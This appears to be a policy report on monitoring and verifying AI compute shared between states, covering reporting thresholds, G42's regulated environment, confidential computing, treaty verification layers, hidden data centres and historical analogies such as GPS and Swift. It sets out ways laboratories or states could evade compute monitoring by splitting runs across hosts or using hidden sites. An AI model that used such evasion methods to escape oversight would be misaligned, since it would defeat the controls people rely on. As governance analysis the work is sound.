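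The audit of compute comes closest to what the sample agreement needs. Providers would use the formula above to calculate each customer's total and report it twice a year. Reporting twice a year is too slow for 20,000 accelerators, because a guest could finish a 10^26 FLOP run in 145 days and have the model in use before the report arrived. With monthly reports, the guest could do about 2 × 10^25 FLOP between reports.

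### What is known about G42's system

The most prominent attempt to build monitoring into a foreign data centre is in Abu Dhabi, where G42 has a system called the Regulated Technology Environment. G42 says it developed the system with guidance from the American and Emirati governments. The company lists physical and digital access controls, staff screening, continuous logging, and separation of the regulated machines from others, and says these controls follow the principles of NIST SP 800-53, an American government security standard.

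The system exists in some form. In an official joint statement after a March 2026 meeting, reprinted by UAE Preferred, the American and Emirati governments described it as "already operational" and said they both regarded it as a "gold-standard framework". This is useful evidence because the US government can see more of the system than the public can. But both governments want the partnership to succeed, so their praise can't replace an audit report.

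The features that would matter most for monitoring were still plans when G42 announced them. The company intends to verify where chips are and to give continuous evidence of who controls them and what they are doing, in what it calls a "common operating picture". It also plans to use cryptography to track the use of compute at "token level". G42 didn't specify in the announcement whether a token is a piece of text that a model processes or a digital credential. If it is a piece of text, the method would suit inference better than training.

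Public statements differ on how far this work has gone. A company release, AAP's *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports*, described the common operating picture as already developed by the two countries. According to the official statement of March 2026, G42 and its American partners were "exploring" one. The company may have used the phrase loosely in the earlier release, to mean a shared understanding between governments.

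In 2025 Al Otaiba, the UAE's ambassador in Washington, promised regular audits, third-party validation and active oversight by both governments, but he named no auditor. Outsiders can't confirm who audits the system, what the auditors have found, or whether American officials can read the logs without asking G42 for them. It is also unclear whether the logs record how much computing each customer does or only which staff enter the building and the network. Logs of staff access alone would reveal theft but not an undeclared training run.

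A state that wants to use G42's machines can ask for more evidence than the public gets. BTW Media's *G42 and the Proof Burden of Sovereign AI Workloads* advises customers to tie each contractual promise to technical evidence, such as lists of administrators, service logs and records of how staff created the encryption keys. A government that hosts foreign guests under a similar system should ask for the same evidence, plus the record of machine hours.

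### When a guest splits a run

A guest can avoid a report by dividing its work among several hosts, much as a criminal splits a large cash deposit to stay under a bank's reporting limit. Suppose four host states each require a report at 10^26 FLOP, and a laboratory splits a run of that size equally among them, using 20,000 accelerators in each. Each host's machines perform 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP in about 36 days, so no host has anything to report.

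The laboratory could run all four sites at once and finish in 36 days, but the sites would have to keep exchanging model updates over long distances, which is slow and causes unusual traffic that a host might notice. The laboratory could instead use one site after another, moving the partly trained model each time. That would take 145 days, but each host would see only one large transfer in and one out, much like a customer moving its files.

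Hosts can do two things about this. The first is to monitor the speed of the computing as well as the total, as Heim and colleagues recommend. A guest needs about 7,900 of the sample agreement's accelerators to reach 10^26 FLOP within a year. If every host reported any guest with more than that, all four would report the laboratory on its first day. The laboratory would then have to find many smaller hosts, which would make the run slower and harder to manage.

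The second is to pool records. The four hosts would send a joint office each customer's identity, its ultimate parent, the dates and the accelerator-hours, and the office would add up the hours. It wouldn't need any of the guest's data. It would need to know the parent company because the laboratory could rent through a different subsidiary in each country. Avellar and Grunewald compare such a system to the one banks use to exchange signs of fraud. Competing cloud companies would be reluctant to show each other their customer lists, so each should report only to the office.

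Even the proposals for the United States and South Korea are more modest than this. In *Redefining National Security Governance through Access and Compute*, published by the Korea Economic Institute, export compliance specialist ChangHee Kim recommends a joint working group to agree on common standards for monitoring compute and for how long data centres keep their access logs. Kim doesn't propose that the two countries exchange the logs, but does call for joint monitoring of "sensitive compute concentration", which would be difficult without exchanging some records.

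Kim would also give each user a compute quota, a limit on how much it may use over a period. A quota has the same weakness as a reporting threshold if each country counts separately, because a company with machines in both countries could use its full quota twice. Common rules for keeping logs are still a sensible start, because two governments can't combine their records if one deletes its logs after a month or counts machine hours differently.

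Records pooled among hosts also omit whatever the guest runs at home. State B's laboratory could combine the 20,000 accelerators in A with the 20,000 that B keeps for itself and reach 10^26 FLOP in 72 days, while A's records would show only half of that computation. A can see the other half only through an agreement that also covers B's domestic machines.

### Why size thresholds are weakening

Everything so far assumes that monitors should look for large runs. This was reasonable when only the largest runs produced the most capable models, but it becomes less reliable as better algorithms let developers reach the same performance with less compute. Heim and colleagues expected this and recommended that regulators constantly re-evaluate the threshold.

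President Biden's order set the 10^26 threshold in October 2023. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months. If that rate has held since the order, a developer could now match a 10^26 FLOP run from October 2023 with about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, which would take the 20,000 accelerators about six days. Yet South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, also uses 10^26 FLOP as the threshold for its risk-management duties, and the Korea Economic Institute notes that phased enforcement will not begin until 2027.

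Governments could lower the reporting threshold. At 10^25 FLOP, a guest with 20,000 accelerators would have to report after two weeks, and at 10^24, after 35 hours. But almost every guest with a substantial share of the machines would pass a threshold that low, so passing it would be weak evidence that the guest's model was dangerous. Avellar and Grunewald also warn that some of the worst uses, such as work on weapons of mass destruction, may not require exceptionally large amounts of compute.

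A threshold can also count machines instead of operations, but governments have chosen very different numbers. Biden's order required reports of clusters above 10^20 operations per second, which would take 100,000 of the sample agreement's accelerators. BIS's November 2026 threshold for restricted companies equals 750 accelerators. The lower number is more useful for an exchange because a host can apply it when the guest signs the contract, without deciding which jobs belong to the same training run.

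The most sensible use for a threshold now is to decide which guests must declare what they are building, what tests they have done and how they will release the model. In 2024, Heim and colleagues wanted regulators to look at other signs of risk too, including the type of training data, the number of users, and whether a model can reach the internet or act with little supervision. Most of these can't be detected by measuring power use. As size becomes a worse guide to risk, overseers need to know more about the content of the work, which is what guests most want to hide.

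### Confidential computing

Guests have good reason to hide what they run, since their model weights sit on machines in a foreign country. Confidential computing helps them by keeping code and data encrypted whenever they are outside a protected area of the chip. Nvidia's H100 and some recent data-centre processors from AMD and Intel support it.

It would leave much of the basic monitoring intact. The provider would still have the guest's identity, machine hours, and power and traffic readings, though it might lose some of the counters on the chips. But it couldn't settle a doubt by looking at what the guest was running. If a guest said it was serving customers while the traffic suggested training, the provider would have to ask the guest to explain.

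Some rules already depend on the provider knowing more than this. BIS's January rule requires the exporter to verify that a recipient that rents out its machines, and the customers who rent them, won't transfer weights trained on the chips to users not disclosed in the licence application. A provider that can't read its guest's files can obtain a promise about this, but it can't directly check that the guest keeps it.

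The same technology could also produce evidence of what a guest runs. The protected part of a chip can sign a statement about the program running there, and anyone who trusts the chipmaker's keys can check the signature. A guest might use this to prove that it had run a particular safety test, or that its training used less than a certain amount of compute, without showing anyone the model. In 2024, Heim and colleagues considered this promising but unproven. One method for verifying training data still required the guest to share sensitive material with the verifier.

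A contract could allow confidential computing on condition that the guest runs a small measuring program inside the protected area. Engineers from both states would examine the code beforehand. Each month the program would produce a signed statement of the operations performed and the size of the largest run. Both states would depend on the chipmaker, probably an American company, to have built the protection properly and kept its keys safe. A rival of the United States would have reason to refuse this arrangement. Allies might accept it, but even they would want to know what happens if someone finds a flaw in the chip.

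Until such programs work reliably, the parties have to choose how much secrecy to give up, and they can choose differently for different machines. Inference for a bank or a hospital could run with full protection and a simple record of machine hours. A guest that wanted thousands of linked accelerators for training would have to accept chip counters and questions as well.

### What each side will ask of the other

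Reciprocity should make monitoring easier to accept. If State A wants monthly reports on State B's laboratories, it must provide the same reports on its own laboratories in B. This gives A a reason to request only information it would be willing to give, and to protect what it receives. B's laboratories will find the reports less insulting if their competitors from A must file them too.

But the same reasoning can lead both sides to ask for very little. A's laboratories will lobby against any question they don't want to answer in B, and B's will do the same. The negotiators may then settle on a short form that no laboratory objects to but that would not reveal a large undeclared run.

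Fear of retaliation can also discourage a state from monitoring its guests closely. Suppose B's provider notices that a laboratory from A is training something it hasn't declared. If B complains, A may restrict B's use of machines in A, so B may prefer not to know. A has much less to lose in a quarrel, so its provider would probably report problems more readily. Laboratories from B, the weaker state, would then receive most of the scrutiny, even though both states had the same formal duty to monitor.

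The agreement can reduce this problem by taking the decision away from B. Both providers would send the same monthly record to both governments and the joint office on a fixed date, whether or not anything looked wrong. For every guest with more than 750 accelerators, the record would list the customer and its ultimate parent, the accelerator-hours, the estimated FLOP, the declared type of work, and whether the power and traffic patterns fit it. B would not have to accuse anyone, since the joint office would ask A's laboratory about any mismatch, just as it would ask B's.

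It would also help if the country that supplies the chips required at least these records as a condition of the licence. Neither A nor B could then bargain them away, and their laboratories would have less reason to lobby for a shorter form. However, the supplier would probably want copies. A and B, having agreed to monitor each other, might then be reporting every month to a supplier that had no duty to tell them anything about its own machines.

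## Verifying an international agreement through shared compute

State A could accurately report everything it runs in State B each month and still break a promise about AI at home. An international agreement therefore also needs evidence about domestic work, which governments have little practice collecting from each other. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The channel would let them discuss an accident, but neither country has promised any limits on AI.

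### Promises that states might make

The simplest promise to write down is a limit on the size of training runs. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for international agreements in *How to Catch a GPU* and found that only four specify a number. The strictest is the draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in which a coalition led by the United States and China would ban runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitor runs above 10^22. Another proposal sets the ban at 10^25 FLOP, and two set it at 10^27. The 20,000 accelerators that each side lends in the sample agreement would reach 10^24 FLOP in 35 hours and 10^27 in four years.

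States could instead require safety tests before release. A developer might have to measure how much a new model would help someone build a weapon of mass destruction, and fix any serious problem before offering the model widely. The other side would need to know that the tests were sound and that the developer released the same model it had tested.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) makes a newer proposal, a waiting period set by American legislation. For perhaps 60 to 90 days, a developer couldn't use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wants to prevent AI models from building their own successors faster than people can follow. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that the waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the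 automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Lifland thinks reducing the risk enough would take years of slowdown and therefore probably a deal with China. Amodei also favours coordination with China, but alongside continued export controls.

A waiting period would be harder to verify than a training limit because it restricts how a model is used, and from outside, a model helping researchers looks much like one answering customers. The verifier would have to know when the developer finished the new model and which models its researchers had used since. The outside evaluators in Amodei's plan, who work inside each company with roughly an employee's access, could find this out, but a rival government is unlikely to admit another country's evaluators on those terms. The monthly records in the sample agreement would also be too infrequent for the 14-day wait that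 Anthropic is trying voluntarily, though a 90-day wait would span three of them.

None of these promises covers everything that drives AI progress. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that if states control only compute, progress will continue through better data and algorithms. Shared machines can provide some evidence about such research, because researchers need compute to test their ideas, but they can develop those ideas anywhere.

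### What a verifier has to establish

Rivals can make such promises without trusting each other. Wagman argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026) that restraint makes sense for each side if it is confident enough that the other is restrained too. Governments can't get that confidence from company reports alone. *Verification of Frontier AI* (United Nations, 2025) notes that current rules in the EU, the United States and China include self-reporting, but that this doesn't replace outside verification.

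*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) says a verifier must establish both that declared work is what the developer says it is and that no large undeclared work exists. Suppose a laboratory from B declares that it spent a month training a small medical model on its 20,000 accelerators in A. To check the declaration, inspectors would need evidence that the declared code and data produced that model, and that the model has the properties the agreement requires. To rule out undeclared work, they would need to account for all the machine time at known sites and then look for undeclared sites.

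For the known sites, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a method called compute accounting. The operator keeps a register of what its chips did, inspectors confirm as much of it as they can, and the operator then shows that the unconfirmed chip-hours are too few for a violation.

The result depends on the size of the site. If inspectors can confirm 95 percent of the hours on 20,000 accelerators, the unconfirmed 5 percent could perform about 10^24 FLOP a month. At that rate, a secret run of 10^26 FLOP would take eight years. On A's 480,000 domestic accelerators, the unconfirmed 5 percent could finish the same run in four months. Inspectors who have learned to account for a shared site would therefore need to be much more precise at A's large domestic sites.

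### Designs for verification and how ready they are

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 Oxford Martin School report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, contains the most detailed design. While a job runs, the hardware produces cryptographic commitments, short strings that make later changes to the data detectable without revealing the data. Later the developer brings the code, data and weights to a neutral data centre that the two states have built and secured together. Computers there check that the material matches the commitments, run the agreed tests on it, and release only the results.

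The commitments could come from the confidential computing features that some chips already have, or from new devices in the network. The report estimates that focused work on devices outside the chip might take as little as several months, whereas new features inside chips would take years. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) develops the network approach, which would record all traffic between a data centre and the outside world without needing a processor that both sides trust. A verifier would still have to analyse this raw evidence to determine how the machines were used.

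Harack and colleagues judge, using deliberately pessimistic assumptions, that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. States can already verify agreements to pool resources, because members of a joint institution normally see what it does with their contributions. They can also verify agreements to transfer chips, provided the sender can tolerate the risk that the recipient will misuse them. Reciprocal access reduces that risk because the chips stay in the lender's country.

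Baker and colleagues drew on 18 expert interviews and the literature to describe six largely independent layers of verification. The last column of the table shows how a shared site could help with each layer.

| Layer | How it works | Main weakness | What a shared site offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips log traces of their work for confidential analysis | States may not trust the supplier; older chips may need replacing | Little, since both sides still depend on the chipmaker |
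| Network taps | Devices vetted by both sides compare traffic between chips with the declared work | The analysis is unproven, and the strongest versions need new hardware | Somewhere to install the devices and try to defeat them |
| Power meters and other sensors | Inspectors compare total use with declared jobs and re-run samples of those jobs | Needs a trusted cluster for the re-runs | Meters that the host already controls |
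| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Depends on how many staff are involved and how loyal they are | Local staff with less loyalty to the guest |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistent answers | Staff may lie well | Staff whom the host can easily reach |
| National intelligence | Each state gathers evidence by its own means | Hard for third parties to check | Some opportunities, at the cost of the guest's trust |

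The authors found a plausible answer to every implementation problem they identified, but they expect that a determined state could get round the first three layers until researchers make substantial progress. The layers that rely on people could start sooner, although nobody knows how well they would work against a government that chose its staff carefully.

Scher and Thiergart conclude that most of the verification mechanisms they studied need years of research, but that physical access can often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras almost immediately if governments let them in.

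*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 hardware mechanisms on a four-point readiness scale. Providers' billing records, rough power monitoring, and software that classifies the jobs of cooperative customers are ready for use. The mechanisms that a treaty needs most, including meters inside chips and cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, are the least mature. Chip meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. If work started now, they would become widespread between 2032 and 2034, after a five-year exchange signed today had expired.

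These timetables differ mainly because the Oxford Martin report relies on devices that operators can add to existing data centres, while chip meters require new chips. Research has advanced since 2025, but *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a late-November paper by American, Chinese and other researchers, still concludes that practical arrangements need more research and testing.

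Verification can be useful without being perfect. Ansari argues that hardware should be tamper-evident, like the seals that nuclear inspectors use. A state could break a seal, but the inspectors would know. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* recommends limiting verification to a narrow set of agreed claims that outsiders can check, and keeping weights, training data and customer data private.

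### What shared machines add

A government that hosts a rival's AI work has local staff at the site before any treaty exists. Technicians replace chips, electricians maintain the power supply, and guards see who comes and goes. If the guest suddenly rewires a cluster or bars local staff from a room, someone will notice. A state that breaks an agreement at home can choose who works on the project, but it has much less choice abroad. However, local staff see only the machines, and the researchers who know what a model is for mostly stay in their own country.

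Shared machines also produce two sets of records, the guest's logs and the provider's and host's measurements. Dong argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that records of which model ran and what it did can be tamper-evident, and that others besides the developer can hold them. At a shared site, a false declaration would have to agree with measurements that the guest doesn't control. The two sets are independent only if different people and equipment produce them, so a provider's record that only copies what the guest's software reports adds nothing.

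The third benefit is practice in verification. Baker and colleagues call for pilot programmes and for teams that deliberately try to defeat a verification system. A and B could do both on the 40,000 accelerators they exchange, under the agreement's existing limited right of inspection. Each month, one government could secretly run an undeclared training job, with the knowledge of a neutral referee, and the other side's inspectors would try to find it. If they found all twelve in a year, the two states could be 95 percent confident that the inspectors would catch at least 78 percent of similar jobs. This figure would be optimistic, because a state that was really cheating would probably hide its work better, but most of these designs have no comparable estimate today.

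### How much each host can see

A hosts half of B's compute but B hosts only 4 percent of A's, so A can observe a much larger share of the other's compute than B can. The exchange covers 40,000 of the two countries' 540,000 accelerators, or about 7 percent.

A decides where to run each project, and it would not run a forbidden one where foreign inspectors could see it. A's 480,000 accelerators at home could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in six days. If A kept all its frontier training there, B could collect five years of clean records and still have no evidence about the work that worried it. The records of B's work in A deserve somewhat more weight, because to keep all its important work out of A, B would have to do that work with only half its machines.

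Voluntary hosting therefore works well as a check against the misuse of borrowed machines, because A and B can see all of those machines. But they also need access to domestic sites if they want to limit what each other's laboratories build.

### Requiring large runs to take place at jointly watched sites

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would solve this problem by making joint observation compulsory. As Koopmanschap and Barten describe it, states would gather their AI chips in monitored facilities, where inspectors would at first have continuous physical access. If the inspectors couldn't determine what some of the hardware was doing, the operator would have to switch it off.

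A milder version would require joint observation only for large training runs. Any large run without joint observation would be a violation, so inspectors wouldn't have to judge its purpose. They would need much less information about the content of ordinary work, which might make the rule easier to accept than detailed reporting on every site.

A could keep its machines at home if it admitted B's inspectors to its biggest sites and altered the others so that they were unsuitable for large training runs. One method Scher and Thiergart consider promising is to limit the connections between groups of chips. For example, a group of 128 chips might have fast links to each other but only a slow link to the outside. The group could still process users' requests, but it couldn't share training updates efficiently with other groups. A would need 3,750 such groups for its 480,000 chips, and a single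 group would take about six years to reach 10^25 FLOP. This protection is getting weaker, because developers are learning to train over slow links and much of the work in reinforcement learning needs little communication between chips.

Compulsory sites would intrude on A far more than the exchange does, because B's inspectors would be present at most of A's important AI work, some of it probably military. Harack and colleagues suggest studying whether states could monitor data centres in containers, which armed forces could move to undisclosed places. That might satisfy the armed forces, but other states would have to trust the monitoring of machines they couldn't locate.

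The rule would also leave the problem of hidden sites unsolved. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably find a data centre that uses more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s. In the main study they rely on, software examining satellite images recognised every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. Smaller centres use the same kind of cooling equipment as hospitals and supermarkets. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors can't rule out an actively hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the larger size would be difficult to hide. Ownership records can help, but they are incomplete. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced chips to an owner, and about a million might remain unaccounted for after a closer search.

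An accelerator in the sample agreement is roughly equal to an H100, so these estimates can be converted into time.

| Limit on a training run | Hidden site of 10,000 | Hidden site of 100,000 | A's 480,000 at home, if nobody inspects them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 2.9 days | 7 hours | 87 minutes |
| 10^25 FLOP | 29 days | 2.9 days | 14 hours |
| 10^26 FLOP | 289 days | 29 days | 6 days |
| 10^27 FLOP | 7.9 years | 289 days | 60 days |

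A hidden site of 10,000 accelerators could exceed a limit of 10^25 FLOP every month, but there would be little reason to build one if the limit were 10^27. As algorithms improve, governments will be under pressure to lower the limit, so hidden sites will matter more. Inspecting A's domestic sites is still the first priority, because A can use 480,000 accelerators there without hiding anything.

### Whether suspension would deter a violation

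An agreement also needs a penalty. Koopmanschap and Barten do not say what should happen after inspectors find a violation. In a reciprocal exchange, the obvious response is to suspend the violator's access.

If B discovers that A has broken a training limit and suspends A's use of the 20,000 accelerators in B, A can take back the 20,000 it lent to B. A then has 500,000 accelerators at home, as many as it used before. It has to move its data and restart some work, but it loses no computing capacity. The same is true if A suspends B, because B can take back the 20,000 accelerators it lent to A.

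A threat deters a state when

p × L > G

where p is the chance of detection, L is the loss that follows, and G is what the state gains by cheating. The condition can be used to find the largest gain that a threat outweighs. At $2 per accelerator-hour, a month's disruption to 20,000 accelerators costs about $29 million. If A cheats at home, B's evidence from the exchange gives it at best a 4 percent chance of noticing, and that assumes A chooses the site at random. The probabilities in the last two rows, and the replacement cost in the last, are assumptions.

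| Situation | Chance of detection | Loss to A | Largest gain the threat outweighs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cheats at home, and both sides take their machines back | 4% | $29 million | $1.2 million |
| A cheats at home, but lets B keep using machines in A for the full five years | 4% | $1.75 billion | $70 million |
| A cheats on the machines in B, and both sides take their machines back | 90% | $29 million | $26 million |
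| Inspectors cover A's domestic sites, and B withholds something that A would have to spend $10 billion to replace | 50% | $10 billion | $5 billion |

The rent for a 10^26 FLOP run is about $139 million, and a successful frontier model can be worth billions. The first three threats are therefore too small to deter a violation. The second is already a generous estimate, since it assumes that a state that has just broken the main agreement would respect a ban on retaliation. In the third row, the penalty is so small that even near-certain detection wouldn't deter a state.

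Deterrence requires better detection and a loss that A can't easily replace. In a like-for-like swap, A can replace the machines it loses with those B was using in A. B would have more influence if it supplied something different, such as a component for chipmaking, or electricity when a new site in A would take two years to open. A's threat against B can be stronger even in an equal swap. If the machines B uses in A are newer than its own, or export controls prevent B from buying more, getting its own machines back doesn't make up for the loss. Suspension would therefore restrain the weaker state more than the stronger one, although the stronger one can do far more with a secret run.

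States can also link the agreement to something outside AI. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China won't accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual one. The same threat might later help to enforce the deal. But restricting trade usually hurts a state's own companies too, so the other side may doubt the threat. A state that relied on a rival for something irreplaceable would also worry that the rival might withhold it during an unrelated dispute, and would start looking for another supplier, which would gradually weaken the threat.

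The speed of detection matters as much as the size of the penalty. A could finish a 10^26 FLOP run at home in less than one monthly reporting period, and it would still know how to build the resulting model after any penalty. Inspectors at A's large sites would therefore need to notice a forbidden run within days.

### What a small exchange can still build

Supporters of small exchanges can reply that an exchange of 20,000 accelerators, though not expected to deter a great power, would let officials learn how to inspect, report and settle disputes while little is at stake. Officials could extend the procedures later.

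Nuclear arms control supports this reply. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls that in early 1963 the American and Soviet disagreement over a complete ban on nuclear tests came down to how many inspections to allow each year. Washington wanted seven and Moscow would accept no more than three. They settled for a treaty that left underground tests legal. But in 1988, each side let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its test site. Two years later they agreed on new verification rules for an older treaty limiting the size of underground tests, and both finally ratified it. The experiment covered only two explosions, but it gave the negotiators shared data about a method they had disputed for years.

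According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI Safety Dialog*, both countries need institutions that can evaluate models and speak with authority, and China still has no body with clear authority to assess the risks of frontier AI. The paper predicts that a layered arrangement, rather than a single treaty, will emerge over at least one to two years. Even a small exchange of compute would force each government to decide who receives the records, who may question a laboratory, and who can commit the state to an answer.

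The claim about trust is weaker. A clean record on shared machines shows that a state behaves well where others are watching. The exchange could make politicians less careful if they treat that record as evidence about domestic laboratories. The 1988 experiment avoided this mistake by testing a measuring method on the activity that the treaty limited. Inspectors would learn little about frontier training from an exchange that handles only customer service.

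The states that most need the practice may be unable to get it. Allies can exchange 20,000 accelerators fairly easily, but they have less reason to suspect each other. An exchange of that size between the United States and China would run into American export controls, which Amodei and many others want to keep. A smaller pilot is more realistic. The two sides could use 700 of the sample agreement's accelerators in a third country, a number that would probably stay below the American licensing threshold. They could test network taps, re-run declared jobs and search for planted ones, without either side having to reveal a valuable model.

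Whether such a pilot leads to wider inspections depends on what the parties agree at the start. They could agree that if the inspectors find a set share of the planted jobs, each side will open one large domestic training site to inspection within a year. A government that refuses to sign such a schedule may still be a good partner for trading machine time, but the other side shouldn't count the trade as progress towards a verified limit on AI.

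## What satellite navigation, payment messaging, nuclear fuel and the space station show

No exchange of AI compute has yet been through a war or a serious breach, so negotiators have to learn from older systems that states share. Five have records long enough to be useful.

| System | What users get | Whose law governs it | Who can cut access |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPS | Position and time from American satellites | The United States | The US government |
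| Swift | Secure messages between banks about payments | Belgium and the EU | The EU and, in practice, the United States |
| Eurodif | Enriched uranium from a plant in France | France | France |
| IAEA fuel bank | An emergency reserve of enriched uranium in Kazakhstan | An agreement between the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and Kazakhstan | The IAEA's Director General, who rules on each request |
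| International Space Station | Research time in orbit | Each partner's own law, in the parts it registers | Each partner, for its own parts |

### GPS and the European alternative

The US Department of Defense built the Global Positioning System (GPS) for its own forces and let everyone else use a less accurate signal. Until 2000 it deliberately added errors to that signal, so a civilian receiver could be wrong by about 100 metres. Other countries had no contract and no vote. American law requires the Secretary of Defense to provide the civilian signal worldwide without charging users directly, and in 1994 the government promised the UN's aviation agency at least six years' notice before ending it. But Congress can change the law, and the promise isn't a treaty.

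The added errors, known as selective availability, also caused trouble for the Americans. During the Gulf War of 1990–91, US forces were short of military receivers and used civilian ones, so the Pentagon had to turn the errors off for a time. The US Coast Guard later built radio stations that broadcast corrections for the errors the Pentagon was still adding.

President Bill Clinton ended the deliberate degradation of civilian GPS signals at midnight on 1 May 2000. In *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals*, Clinton (2000) added that the United States had shown it could deny the signal in a single region when its security was threatened. Because it had this more precise method, it no longer degraded the signal everywhere. In 2007 the United States decided to buy new satellites without the feature, and the government promises on its web page *Selective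 Availability* never to use it again.

Europe built its own system, Galileo, anyway. In February 1999 the European Commission had argued that Europe should not leave safety-critical navigation under foreign control. Aviation Today's *The Real Reason Selective Availability Was Turned Off* (2000) collected rumours about Clinton's motives, including that he wanted to undercut the Europeans. The rumours contradicted each other, so they are poor evidence, and if Clinton did have that aim, he failed. In November 2007, two months after the American decision about new satellites, EU governments agreed to fund Galileo with public money because a private consortium had failed to finance it. Its first services began in December 2016, almost 18 years after the Commission argued for it. Europe also wanted contracts and jobs for its space industry, so it's hard to tell how much the fear of a cutoff mattered.

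Britain then had a similar problem with Galileo. As an EU member it had contributed about £1.2 billion. When it left, it lost its automatic right to the encrypted signal for governments, and its companies could no longer work on the most secure parts of the system. Britain considered building its own satellites but dropped the plan in 2020.

GPS differs from compute because its satellites broadcast to everyone. Another receiver costs the operator nothing, and the operator can't monitor who uses the signal. A compute provider knows its customers and can cut off one without affecting the others. A host that gave up one way to cut off a guest, such as a remote switch in the chips, would offer even less reassurance than Clinton did, because it would still control the electricity, the permits and the guest's account.

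### Who can disconnect a bank from Swift

Banks use Swift to send each other payment instructions. Swift doesn't move the money, but a bank without it has to find slower or less secure ways to arrange foreign payments. Swift is a Belgian cooperative owned by financial institutions, and it connects more than 11,000 of them and their corporate customers.

Swift says it has no authority to make sanctions decisions and must follow EU regulations because it is a Belgian company. The G10 central banks, led by Belgium's, oversee its security and resilience. A wider forum, created in 2012, includes the central banks of China and Russia. The forum gave Russia information about how Swift was supervised, but no say over who could use it.

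In March 2012 the EU prohibited Swift from serving Iranian banks that were under EU sanctions. In a statement, Swift's chief executive called disconnection an "extraordinary and unprecedented step", but Swift complied. Many of those banks returned in January 2016, after the EU removed them from its sanctions list.

Swift suspended some Iranian banks again in November 2018, although this time the EU was trying to stop European companies from obeying American sanctions. bne IntelliNews' *SWIFT suspends Iranian banks' use of interbank transfer network* recounts that the US Treasury Secretary, Steven Mnuchin, had warned Swift to disconnect any Iranian institution that Washington named or risk sanctions itself. Reuters' *SWIFT Says Suspending Some Iranian Banks' Access to Messaging System* (2018) noted that the only reason Swift gave was the stability and integrity of the financial system. Swift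 was subject to European law, but its members needed access to dollars, and it evidently feared American sanctions more.

The EU acted within a week of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2022/345* (2022) barred payment messaging services to seven Russian banks and their majority-owned Russian subsidiaries from 12 March 2022. Rappler (2022) reported that the EU left out the banks that handled energy payments because several member states still depended on Russian gas and oil. Sberbank, the largest Russian bank, lost its access in June, when the EU also agreed to phase out most Russian oil. In July 2025 the EU went further and banned all transactions with certain Russian banks.

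Russia had prepared by running its own messaging system since 2014, but in March 2022 the system had only about 400 users and worked inside Russia, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2022). Its user count was less than 4 percent of Swift's membership. China's cross-border payment system, which dates from 2015, also had a much smaller reach than Swift.

A payment network is valuable because everyone else uses it, so a small substitute is a poor one. By contrast, a laboratory that loses 400 accelerators in State A can do the same work on 400 elsewhere, and can rebuild its capacity gradually if it can get the chips. Cutting off compute should therefore be less damaging than cutting off Swift when chips are easy to buy, and more damaging when export controls or shortages make them scarce.

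### How the US Treasury searches European payment data

Political scientists use the term "weaponised interdependence" for exploiting shared networks to cut others off or to watch them. Swift has been used for both. Soon after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury began ordering Swift to hand over payment messages to trace terrorists' money. The Treasury could do this because Swift kept a copy of all relevant messages on a server in the United States. On 1 January 2010 Swift began storing some messages only in Europe, so the Treasury needed European consent to get them.

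The European Parliament rejected a first agreement. A second took effect in August 2010, and the full text is available as CVCE's *Agreement on the processing and transfer of financial messaging data* (2013), in an online archive of European history. It works as follows:

1. The Treasury asks Swift for particular categories of messages, explains why it needs them, and sends a copy of the request to Europol, the EU's police agency. It may not ask for data on the Single Euro Payments Area, the scheme for ordinary euro transfers.
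2. Europol checks that the request is as narrow as possible. Only after Europol confirms this must Swift send the data.
3. The Treasury may search the data only if it already has evidence that links the subject of the search to terrorism. It may not use data mining or automated profiling.
4. Independent overseers, including one whom the European Commission appoints, can question any search and block it.
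5. The Treasury deletes data it hasn't extracted within five years. It passes useful leads to European authorities, who can also ask it to run searches for them.

Either side can suspend the agreement immediately if the other breaches it, or end it for any reason with six months' notice. The safeguards continue to apply to data the Treasury has already received.

The overseers do use their powers. The European Commission's *Joint Review Report of the implementation of the Agreement* (2022) covers the three years to November 2021, in which American analysts ran 29,807 searches. The overseers checked all of them within one working day, questioned 697 (about one in 43) and blocked 114 for being too broad. In return, European authorities received 47,845 leads and submitted 508 requests, although 202 of the searches found nothing.

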